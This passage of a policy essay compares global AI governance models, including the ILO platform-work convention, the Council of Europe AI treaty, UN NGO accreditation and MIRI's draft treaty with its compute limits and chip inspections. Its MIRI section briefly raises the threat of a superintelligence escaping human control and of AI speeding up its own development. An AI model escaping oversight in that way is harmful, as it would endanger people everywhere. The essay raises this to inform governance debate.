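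The EU had a point, because employers and workers together hold half of the votes in the full conference, and once they agree on a text, a government that reopens it risks losing the treaty. Giving firms seats can therefore shift power away from governments even when the firms are a small minority.

### What the treaty requires of automated systems

The conference adopted the treaty on 12 June 2026 as Convention No. 193, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The table compares the treaty's rules on automated systems with what the ITUC had requested the year before.

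| Subject | ITUC's position in 2025 | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Keep the text agreed in 2025 | Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems monitor them or make decisions, and how this affects their work |
| Explanation | In writing, for any decision affecting rights, conditions or access to work | In writing, on request, for significant decisions that harm the worker |
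| Review | By a human being, with a right to appeal | "As appropriate", with "appropriate human involvement" |
| Bargaining | Platforms must consult workers' representatives about the systems | No specific duty to consult on them |
| Approval before use | By a public authority, unless a collective agreement covers the system | None |
| Source code | Open to the authority | No right of access; states must protect commercially sensitive information |

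Another article requires states to ensure "responsible use" of these systems, consistent with basic rights such as a safe workplace and the freedom to join a union. Under it, a platform would find it hard to defend an algorithm that singled out union organizers or rewarded couriers for speeding. The convention also has a general article on access to dispute resolution.

The vague wording leaves much to later interpretation. De Stefano and Vogt, who are both on the workers' side, think "appropriate human involvement" must mean a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, writing for employers in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, think it is hard to know how countries will apply these articles. They report that the articles were fiercely contested, partly because opponents thought the ILO had a mandate to regulate labour but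 not technology.

The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected to binding rules for a fast-changing part of the economy. RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and similar groups, lists 11 governments that abstained, including Britain, India and Russia. (It also lists Germany, which Dawn counts among the supporters.)

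The two governments that voted against had four votes between them, and the 11 that abstained had 22, so at least four of the votes against and 14 of the abstentions came from employers or workers, presumably almost all of them employers. Even so, Bot Populi's article reports that most employers voted for the treaty. The World Employment Confederation's president said she was "reasonably satisfied" in *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026).

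The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it enters into force a year after the second ratification, which will be June 2027 at the earliest. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the recommendation, which would have explained how to apply the treaty, was left unfinished for lack of time.

### Voting on one's own constraints

The main objection to giving firms seats is that they would vote on rules meant to restrain them. A judge can't hear a case in which she has a financial interest, and a company that sells grid controllers has an interest in a loose limit on injuries.

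The ILO negotiations partly support this. Employers lost every vote on whether there should be a treaty, but the final text leaves out the approval procedure and the access to source code that unions wanted, and it softens the rule on human review. The delays that Anousha P. describes also helped employers more than workers, because platforms could carry on as before without a treaty. Workers therefore had more reason to accept a weak compromise before the conference ended.

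Employers were only partly responsible for this. Several governments also wanted short and flexible rules, and the EU praised the convention for leaving room for national systems. A text for 187 countries with very different labour laws would probably have been vague even if employers had not taken part.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work gives some idea of what lawmakers do when companies can lobby but not vote. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whereas the ILO's treaty only provides for a review afterwards. The directive also requires states to presume that platform workers are employees if the facts suggest that the platform controls them. But European governments were already more sympathetic to such rules, so employers' lack of a vote can't explain the whole difference.

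Defenders of seats for firms reply that rules drafted without them may be unworkable. This is plausible for AI, where a regulator could easily demand a test that nobody knows how to run. The demand for source code may be an example. If a platform's ranking system learned from millions of past deliveries, its code may reveal little about why one courier gets fewer jobs than another, and an inspector would also need the trained model and the data. An engineer from a platform could have pointed this out. But the employers reportedly complained about commercial secrets, and by the union side's account, most of their amendments aimed to let countries keep their existing practices.

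Spain has a stricter rule. Since 2021 companies there have had to tell workers' representatives about the parameters and rules of the algorithms that affect working conditions. Bot Populi's article quotes an assessment that unions and labour inspectors have made little use of the law because they aren't equipped to deal with algorithms. Giving companies more votes wouldn't have solved this, though unions might have used the law more if they had money to hire experts.

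Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the EU directive into national law, so it is too early to tell whether its stricter rules are workable.

The Seoul commitments are a harder test for the argument from expertise. By that argument, the companies' frameworks should have been the most precise safety rules anyone had written, because the companies had the knowledge and nobody else had a vote. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits. The companies may not have known how to estimate the risks, given how weak the methods of 2025 were, or they may have known enough but preferred not to commit themselves. Either way, their control over the text did not produce the kind of limit that a global AI specification needs.

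Firms' demands also depend on which firms have seats. An older ILO convention bars employment agencies from charging job seekers fees, and the agencies wanted the same ban for platforms. Unions wanted it too, but it didn't get into the treaty. So the employers' group included businesses that would have gained from stricter rules for their competitors. In Seoul, all the signatories were developers, and none represented the hospitals, banks or grid operators that buy AI and bear some of the risk when it fails.

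If a world conference on AI copied the ILO, companies that buy AI would dominate the employers' seats, because few countries have a company that builds the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic would have to share the single American employer's vote with the rest of American business. This would greatly weaken the objection that firms would be voting on their own rules, but not remove it, since developers could still fund the employers' federations and supply their experts.

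The workers' seat would be harder to copy. The ILO could seat unions as the employers' counterpart because unions have members, elected officers and a century of experience in bargaining with employers. The people who repair the grid's lines may have a union, but the far larger number who live under the lines and pay for the electricity have no organization that could nominate a delegate for them.

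## How civil-society groups get a seat: the Council of Europe convention and UN accreditation

Many organizations, such as consumer associations, disability charities and human rights groups, would offer to speak for people affected by AI, but none has the kind of vote that unions and employers have at the ILO. In most international negotiations these groups attend as observers, and governments decide which of them may attend and when they must leave the room. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, negotiated the first international treaty devoted to AI this way.

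### A treaty with 68 observers

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the participants were the member states, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. No African state took part, and neither did India or China, although the preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework". Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

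Organizations could become observers quickly. In January 2023 four of them, including the European Consumer Organisation and the Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft, each gave a presentation to the AI committee negotiating the treaty and were admitted at the same meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). Companies could also attend, and Meta and Microsoft did.

The observers could speak and comment in plenary sessions, but governments wrote the text elsewhere. In September 2022 the United States proposed a drafting group made up only of "potential Parties", the countries that could sign the treaty. Canada and Britain spoke in favour. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) maintains that the committee never formally approved the proposal, but that the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's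 *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the United States had pressured the Council's staff.

AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and several other observers wrote to the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, who chaired the Council of Europe committee negotiating the convention. They asked to join the drafting group, or at least to sit in on its meetings. Four member states supported letting observers follow the drafting more closely, but Britain and the EU preferred to keep the group closed. In January 2023 the committee upheld the decision to keep it closed.

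In return, the committee let observers propose wording before each drafting session. Within days after each session, they would receive the new text with the reasons for each change, and could comment again.

This was a real concession, because an observer who read quickly could react to every clause. But observers still couldn't see which government had asked for a clause, so they couldn't tell voters whom to blame. Schneider argued that involving the public in a treaty doesn't mean opening every meeting, and that civil society had already helped with the preparatory studies from 2019 to 2021. Negotiators also find it easier to drop a demand when nobody at home has heard them make it. That is a reasonable ground for excluding even silent observers, but it applies to almost every negotiation, and the people harmed by the exclusion are those whose governments don't represent them well.

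### What the convention says about companies

On content, the excluded groups mainly wanted the convention to cover the public and private sectors equally and to contain no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Many organizations asked negotiators for both in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*.

Civil-society groups did not get their way on security. The final treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence entirely and does not require states to apply its rules to AI activities that protect their national security interests.

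Civil-society groups got a compromise on whether the treaty would cover private companies. In January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), an American-led effort to limit the treaty to public bodies brought the talks to a stalemate, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign. Article 3 of the final text requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts". It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report.

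On the power grid, a controller that a company runs under contract with a ministry would come under the full treaty, while a private utility that bought the same controller for its own lines might face only a code of conduct. The treaty sets no limit on injuries in either case. It calls on states to promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate".

The first draft had covered only the public sector, so the text did move towards what the groups wanted. It is hard to say how much of this change they achieved themselves, since several governments had asked for the same thing. The drafting group excluded both Meta and AlgorithmWatch, but exclusion matters less to a group if a state in the negotiations already wants the same thing. Powerful governments were arguing for lighter duties on companies, whatever their motives, while no comparable bloc was arguing against the security exemption.

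By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The treaty was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through its AI Act. Norway will also apply them to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States signed in 2024, after winning the concession on companies, but has not ratified the treaty, and President Trump's rejection of global control makes ratification unlikely soon.

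Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the parties will oversee it, and only states and the EU will have seats there. The conference is to cooperate with other "stakeholders", including through public hearings "where appropriate".

### Consultative status at the UN

The UN has a permanent procedure for admitting organizations. Its Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) can grant them *consultative status*, which lets them enter UN buildings, organize events, submit written statements and speak at some meetings. ECOSOC's *Resolution 1996/31* (1996) sets the rules. It distinguishes consultation from participation, so no organization may have the same rights as a state, even a state without a seat on ECOSOC.

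An organization seeking UN accreditation applies to the UN's staff with its constitution and accounts. It must have existed for at least two years and have a headquarters, an executive officer, a democratically adopted constitution, and either recognized standing in its field or a representative character. Its members must control its policies. Most of its money should come from them, and if it doesn't, the organization must explain why. It must also declare any government support.

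A committee of 19 states, which ECOSOC elects for four years, then examines the application. These elections are barely contested. In 2026, 20 candidates ran for the 19 seats, because four of the UN's five regional blocs put forward exactly as many candidates as they had seats, according to CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee*. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all won seats, although UN reports list them for reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN on human rights.

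In the meeting, the chair reads out each applicant's name and asks for comments. If nobody speaks, the committee recommends the group and ECOSOC normally agrees. If any member asks a question, the staff send it to the applicant and the application waits for the answer. A UN transcript records India asking the Ambedkar Association of North America, named after the Indian jurist who fought caste discrimination, how it managed with expenses above its income. China asked the Arab Foundations Forum for its 2026 work plan. Neither question is absurd, but members can ask new ones at each session, and the application waits each time.

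The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited 15 years for UN accreditation, the longest wait on record according to CIVICUS Lens' *The NGO Committee must be reformed*. It was accredited in 2022, after its supporters took the case to ECOSOC, which can overrule the NGO Committee.

Waiting times for UN accreditation may be getting longer. At its session in early 2026, the UN NGO Committee approved 62% of new applications and 17% of those it had deferred before. At its next session that year, it approved 71 of 102 new applications but only 19 of the 361 deferred ones, or about 5%, according to *UN NGO Committee resumed session*, by the International Service for Human Rights. China, Pakistan and India asked more than half of the questions. If every deferred group had a 5% chance of approval at each session, with two sessions a year, the average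 wait would be almost ten years, compared with about three at the earlier rate of 17%.

In the same session, the committee closed 49 applications because the groups had stopped answering. Two of those groups had been replying for more than eight years. The open letter *NGOs call for fairer ECOSOC accreditation process* (2026), from the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs (VNGOC) and 125 other organizations, asked the UN for a faster, fairer and more transparent procedure. Some states answer that groups also abuse the system, and that governments have a right to know who is addressing them. Those concerns would justify asking a group one thorough set of questions, but hardly questioning it for eight years.

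More than 6,000 organizations have consultative status. The official list (ECOSOC 2023) includes Greenpeace, the Franciscans and HelpAge International. In 2007 roughly two-thirds of accredited groups had their headquarters in Europe or North America, where about 16% of the world's people lived. Asia had about 16% of the groups and 60% of the people. Europe and North America therefore had about 15 times as many groups per person as Asia. Africa's share has grown since, but groups with headquarters in New York, Geneva and Brussels are still heavily represented.

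### One objection is enough

An organization without consultative status can apply to attend a particular conference. For many General Assembly meetings, the Assembly's president draws up a list of applicants and sends it to all 193 members under the *no-objection procedure*. A group may attend if no state objects before the deadline. One objection is normally enough to exclude it, and the objecting state rarely has to explain itself in public.

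In 2016 Egypt, on behalf of 51 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, objected to 11 gay and transgender groups attending a UN meeting on AIDS, which affects gay men and transgender women far more than most people. In 2022 Russia blocked 27 organizations from UN talks on cybersecurity, and Ukraine blocked five Russian ones.

A similar rule applies wherever a body admits observers by consensus. China has repeatedly blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, from becoming an observer at the UN's intellectual property agency because one of the foundation's affiliates is in Taiwan.

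If each of the 193 states independently objected to only one applicant in a thousand, they would still exclude about one group in six. In practice, objections cluster on a few subjects, such as sexuality, Taiwan, caste and the conduct of particular governments. An association for power-line safety would probably get in, while a group that wanted a global AI specification to forbid systems that pick out protesters would probably be excluded. That group would have no chance to answer a committee's questions or appeal to ECOSOC.

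The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 was easier to enter. Organizations had to be accredited and registered, and individuals could not attend in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It is unclear whether one government could block an applicant. The categories on the UN's registration page were governments, the private sector, academia and "Others", which included charities and unions. The organizers wanted each of the four themes to have one co-chair from a government and one from outside government, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

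The fisherman at the reservoir could have gone to Geneva only if an organization had registered him. Governments probably found it easy to admit organizations freely because nothing the meeting produced would be binding. The Council of Europe had also let organizations take part freely in the preparatory studies, but it excluded them when the drafting started.

### Macdonald's case for organizations

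The political theorist Terry Macdonald argues in *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008) that organizations like these could be proper representatives, not just guests. In her view, democracy exists to give people control over public power, meaning power that can seriously restrict how they live. States hold such power, but so do large companies, international agencies and sometimes charities, often over people in other countries. For example, someone in Kenya can't vote in the country whose firm decides how an AI system will treat her.

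Macdonald therefore defines a constituency by the power that affects its members, instead of by territory. Everyone whose life a particular power affects in this way is a *stakeholder* and should have a say in how its holder uses it. One person can belong to many constituencies. On the shared grid, the villagers under the lines in North and South would form one constituency, and the repair crews another.

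It would be impractical to hold an election for every such constituency. Macdonald replies that elections do two things, and that other arrangements could do both. Elections authorize someone to speak for a group, and they hold her to account because the group can find out what she did and withdraw that authority. An association of villagers could do both without an election if it met regularly, instructed its delegate, published what she said in the talks and replaced her when she ignored its members.

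Even a campaign group in Geneva that writes excellent reports about villagers would fail this test, because the villagers never gave it a mandate and can't withdraw one. ECOSOC similarly requires an organization's members to control its policies. But the members of a European charity are usually its donors, while the people it speaks for live somewhere else.

The test is also unfair to some of the groups that matter most. Political prisoners, small children and people living under a dictator who has banned associations can't hold a meeting and instruct a delegate. If only authorized organizations could speak, the best-represented people would be those who are already free to organize. It seems better to separate giving evidence about people from making decisions for them. A human rights group can give evidence about prisoners without a mandate from them, because the value of the evidence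 depends on whether it is true. The group needs a mandate to vote or accept a compromise on their behalf.

### Nobody elected them

Governments that dislike a group's message often point out that nobody elected it, though this complaint sounds odd from unelected governments. The lack of election is no reason to refuse such groups a hearing, but it is a reason not to give them votes, because people who join many organizations would be represented many times over and people who join none would be left out.

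Counting organizations also revives the Sybil attack in a form that eye scans can't prevent, because no fake people are involved. In the reservoir example, if each organization is one party in the bargain, and there is one farmers' association and one fishermen's association, both sides score 0.70, as they did when a border separated them. Suppose the farmers then set up nine more associations, which breaks no rule, and all of them ask for the summer's water. The farmers now hold ten of the eleven lottery tickets, and the Nash solution becomes the split plan in about 15% of summers and the farmers' plan in the rest. The farmers' score rises to 0.96 and the fishermen's falls to 0.10.

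Some organizations are fronts that appear independent but speak for a government or a company. Diplomats call government fronts GONGOs, for government-organized non-governmental organizations. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 groups from China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that had consultative status, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. Such groups can use up speaking time and praise the government in sessions about its record.

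Corporate front groups can be harder to spot because their members may be genuine. The International Tobacco Growers' Association presented itself as the voice of farmers in poor countries. Industry documents disclosed in American lawsuits showed that cigarette companies paid for it and saw it as a "front" for lobbying the World Health Organization. Many of the farmers really did fear for their income, but the companies had decided which farmers the diplomats would hear. An AI developer could do the same with the patients, teachers or small businesses that depend on its products.

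### Constituencies, disclosure and travel money

One remedy is to let groups organize themselves into constituencies with a fixed number of places, so that nobody gains places by founding more associations. ECOSOC's 1996 rules already allow groups with similar aims to form a joint committee. The UN Committee on World Food Security went much further in its 2009 reform. Civil-society groups there run their own mechanism with 11 constituencies, including small farmers, landless people, agricultural workers, Indigenous peoples and people who fish for a living. The groups choose their own speakers, who can intervene in negotiations as governments do, but only governments take the final decision.

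There is some evidence that this worked. The mechanism's delegates negotiated alongside governments over guidelines on rights to land, fisheries and forests, which the committee endorsed in 2012. Under the guidelines, states should respect customary rights not recorded in law, as many of the groups had urged. But the guidelines are voluntary, so governments may have been less concerned about who helped write them.

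The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives civil society votes. Of the 20 voting seats on its board, one goes to organizations from rich countries, one to organizations from developing countries, and one to communities living with the diseases. These three members and seven governments form a bloc of ten, and a decision needs two-thirds of that bloc as well as two-thirds of the donors' bloc. The three can therefore stop a decision with the support of just one government, which is far more power than any observer has. But the Fund distributes money, and a government that dislikes its decisions can decline a grant, whereas a global AI specification would be meant to bind even countries that don't want it.

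Disclosure of funding is supposed to expose front groups, and its record is mixed. ECOSOC already requires groups to declare government money and to report every four years, and the Chinese groups had passed these checks. Fight Impunity, the Brussels organization at the centre of the 2022 corruption scandal in the European Parliament, was not on the EU's lobbying register, yet members of the Parliament worked with it openly. At the UN climate conference in 2023, participants had to state their affiliation for the first time. Campaigners then counted 2,456 fossil-fuel lobbyists, compared with 636 the year before. The conference was also much larger, so part of the increase came from more lobbyists attending. Disclosure clearly made lobbyists easier to find, though it did not keep them out and was not meant to.

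Governments can also use disclosure against genuine groups. India's question about the Ambedkar Association's accounts was a request for financial transparency, and CIVICUS Lens reports that increasingly restrictive funding rules have stifled thousands of groups inside India. A rule that required the same few facts to be published about every organization, and barred states from asking for more, would be harder to abuse.

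Travel money has the best record of the three, although the evidence is a single long case. In 1985 the General Assembly set up a fund to bring Indigenous representatives to UN meetings, and it later extended the fund to the talks on a declaration of Indigenous peoples' rights. From 1995 a special accreditation procedure also admitted Indigenous organizations without consultative status. Indigenous delegates argued over the text with governments for more than a decade and held out for a right to self-determination that several governments wanted to remove. The declaration kept that right when the Assembly adopted it in 2007 by 143 votes to 4. In the final months, though, the talks were mainly between governments, and African governments obtained changes that protected the territorial unity of states.

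## Seating by power: proposed enforceable agreements on advanced AI

Some researchers begin with enforcement, because travel grants can bring more people into a negotiation but can't make an unwilling government comply with the result. They would give the decisive seats to the states that could wreck an agreement on advanced AI and to those that could stop others from wrecking it.

### A treaty with two governors

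Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The treaty would ban anyone from building a superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

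Nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, so the draft limits the computation used to train an AI model. Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Developers would need permission for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for anything smaller. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses and would rather limit what a model can do. But an inspector can count operations, so these limits would be a workable, if crude, global AI specification.

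An Executive Council would run the treaty, and its only founding members would be the United States and China. They would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work. Every new measure would need the consent of both, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Each training run between the two limits would need American and Chinese inspectors on site and their written approval. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a language model in this range would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments.

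Other states could join, attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. The Council could amend the treaty by itself, and its changes would bind every party. About 21% of the world's people live in the United States and China, so nearly four-fifths would live under rules their own governments could not change.

Scher and colleagues' main argument for this is that AI changes quickly, and a treaty that many governments have to amend would fall behind. They expect other states that are very powerful, or that have leverage over AI development, to negotiate seats on the Council.

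### Finding the chips

The limits would work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few companies can make them. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would then have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

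Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster below the limit could do little harm at first. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year. After three more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could do in about a month what takes them two years today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms and chip design, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers.

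If one state suspected another of running a secret project, the Council could demand entry to the site within 24 hours, but only if both members agreed. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Nevada. China would still have other ways to get information, because the draft lets each side keep spying on the other and entitles both to everything the technical body learns. Other parties have no right to all of those findings, so Nigeria would mostly have to rely on what one of the two told it.

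The treaty might now need more intrusive inspections than its drafters hoped. In August 2025 they thought existing AI models were too weak to help much in building stronger ones, so controls on training would be enough. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, and gave evidence that this was speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Scher and colleagues had warned that once models could help in this way, inspectors would also have to control how people run them. Council members would then learn far more about other countries' affairs.

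### What outsiders would face

A state that stayed out of the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Sellers of other advanced chips would need the technical body's approval. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, which would give governments a reason to join.

The draft would also let any party take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres, if there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build a superintelligence. Sanctions and other pressure would normally have to come first. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could presumably block a finding against an American airstrike.

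Protective Actions could be taken even against states that never signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues justify this by the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter ties that right to an "armed attack", and few governments would accept that training an AI model is one. Their argument depends on the danger being as great as they believe. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten people everywhere, including in the country that built it.

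A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its AI chips and chip-making machines, and it could still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers like these may fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built bombs despite sanctions.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Another way to enforce an agreement is to make membership valuable. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies, who add more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain, use that position to found a club. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and large amounts of cloud computing from states that refuse the rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains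 a similar plan, a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict outsiders' access to the best AI chips.

In O'Keefe's plan, an international body would write the standards, and members would put them into their own laws. Experts and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its chips. The standards would cover only catastrophic risks, so North and South would have to settle the injury limit for their power grid themselves.

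Countries that expect to receive benefits would help shape the package from the beginning, which would give poorer states more influence than MIRI's draft does. But the benefits have to be generous enough to attract members without helping any that later defect. A state that received chips could leave and keep them. Access to an AI model that runs abroad avoids this, because the owner can cut it off, but the recipient would then depend on the owner's goodwill.

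Pax Silica, the American initiative on chips and minerals, resembles the club's outer shell. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a "coalition of capable partners" in remarks that the Hudson Institute published. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* likewise describes membership as geared towards what each country can contribute. Taiwan has not signed but has endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

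So far its members have not used this leverage to require safety. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration in June 2026 that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

The same month, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Taken literally, this included the citizens of every other Pax Silica country. A State Department representative saw no conflict between the restriction and the coalition. O'Keefe had suggested that allies might want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of stronger members, but Pax Silica evidently had none that could prevent the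 restriction. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an otherwise enthusiastic essay about the coalition, warns Washington against treating its partners as vassals.

China is the most important country missing from a club of allies. O'Keefe thought the scheme would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside. The same development led Dalrymple to stop expecting governments to coordinate.

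### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into one agreement through the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails. First, AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

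These principles contain no limit that an inspector could test, though Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. G20 leaders will then meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). In the meantime, Britain will prioritise the international agreement over a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

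The "we" in the first guardrail could mean the users of an AI system, the G20's governments or all of humanity. Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, which do not choose their governments in contested national elections, and excludes Pakistan, which has about 255 million people. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before the announcement, so those two firms were able to give their views before most of the world's governments.

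Britain wants to act as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Its advantages in that role include a respected testing institute, whose help it is offering to other countries. However, it was one of the seven founders of Pax Silica, which China may hold against it.

The G20 has no charter and takes no formal votes. Its leaders issue declarations by consensus, and these have no legal force. Even a full member's participation can depend on the host. In November 2025, President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit. To make the compact enforceable, governments would have to turn it into a treaty or national laws, and the United States and China could each refuse.

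### Baruch's veto and the IAEA's Board

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to a UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

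The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before controls, and it refused to give up the veto. When the commission voted that December, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. After that vote, Moscow had good reason to keep its veto, because it would have lost nearly every dispute under majority rule. In 1948 it vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the plan, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

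Baruch was right that a veto protects violators, and MIRI's draft has this flaw. But the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted without a veto, so it preferred to build its own bomb. The United States could also wait, since it was the only country that had one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses a compromise. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, each with one vote. The outgoing Board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of materials such as uranium, and then the most advanced state in any region that the ten leave out. This usually fills 13 seats. The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members by region. The advanced states are certain of their seats, but they need the votes of at least five elected members for a majority of the whole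 Board.

No member of the Board has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against. But the Board can't impose sanctions itself. It has to refer the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes.

Scher and colleagues offer the IAEA's Board as the model for their Executive Council, but the Council would be very different because two states would have vetoes, while none of the Board's 35 members has one. The great powers also gave up less in the IAEA than they would in an AI agreement. The agency mainly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons, and its controls do not cover the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers. Inspectors of advanced AI would have to spend most of their time in the United States and China.

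Seating the most advanced states also gives governments that want more influence a reason to become more advanced. In AI, that might mean building the data centres that the agreement is supposed to limit.

### Bargaining between unequal states

Power can shape a deal even if the parties have equal votes. Suppose three states would share one unit of benefit from AI if they made a deal. Large has 100 million people, Strong has 40 million and most of the computing power, and Small has 10 million. Without a deal, Large would get 0.05, Strong 0.40 and Small 0.05, a total of 0.50, so cooperation would add another 0.50.

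If each state values the benefit in proportion to its share, and the bargaining weights add up to 1, the Nash solution from the power grid example becomes very simple. Each state gets its no-deal share d plus its weight w times the extra benefit:

$$x_i = d_i + w_i\,(1 - d_1 - d_2 - d_3)$$

| Weights | Large | Strong | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Equal | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
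| By computing power (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| By population, if every no-deal share were 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

With equal weights, Strong still gets more than half of the total, because the formula guarantees its fallback of 0.40. Weighting by population only reduces its share from 0.57 to 0.53, while lowering its fallback to 0.05 cuts the share to 0.28. A campaigner for Large should therefore worry about Strong's fallback at least as much as about the voting rule. Weighting by computing power counts Strong's advantage twice, once in its fallback and again in its weight.

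An equal split per person would give Strong 0.27. It can get 0.40 by walking out, so it would refuse, like the fisherman who owned the sluice gate. (Dalrymple's game between rivals for ARIA sidestepped this by assuming that they would share the benefits almost equally.)

Denying chips to outsiders also changes what each party would get without a deal. Suppose Strong can cut the no-deal shares of Large and Small from 0.05 to 0.01. Under the computing-power weights, Large's share then falls from 0.10 to 0.07 and Small's from 0.08 to 0.04. The chip rules in MIRI's draft and O'Keefe's plan are meant as safety measures, but they would also strengthen the founders' position in negotiations over money or seats.

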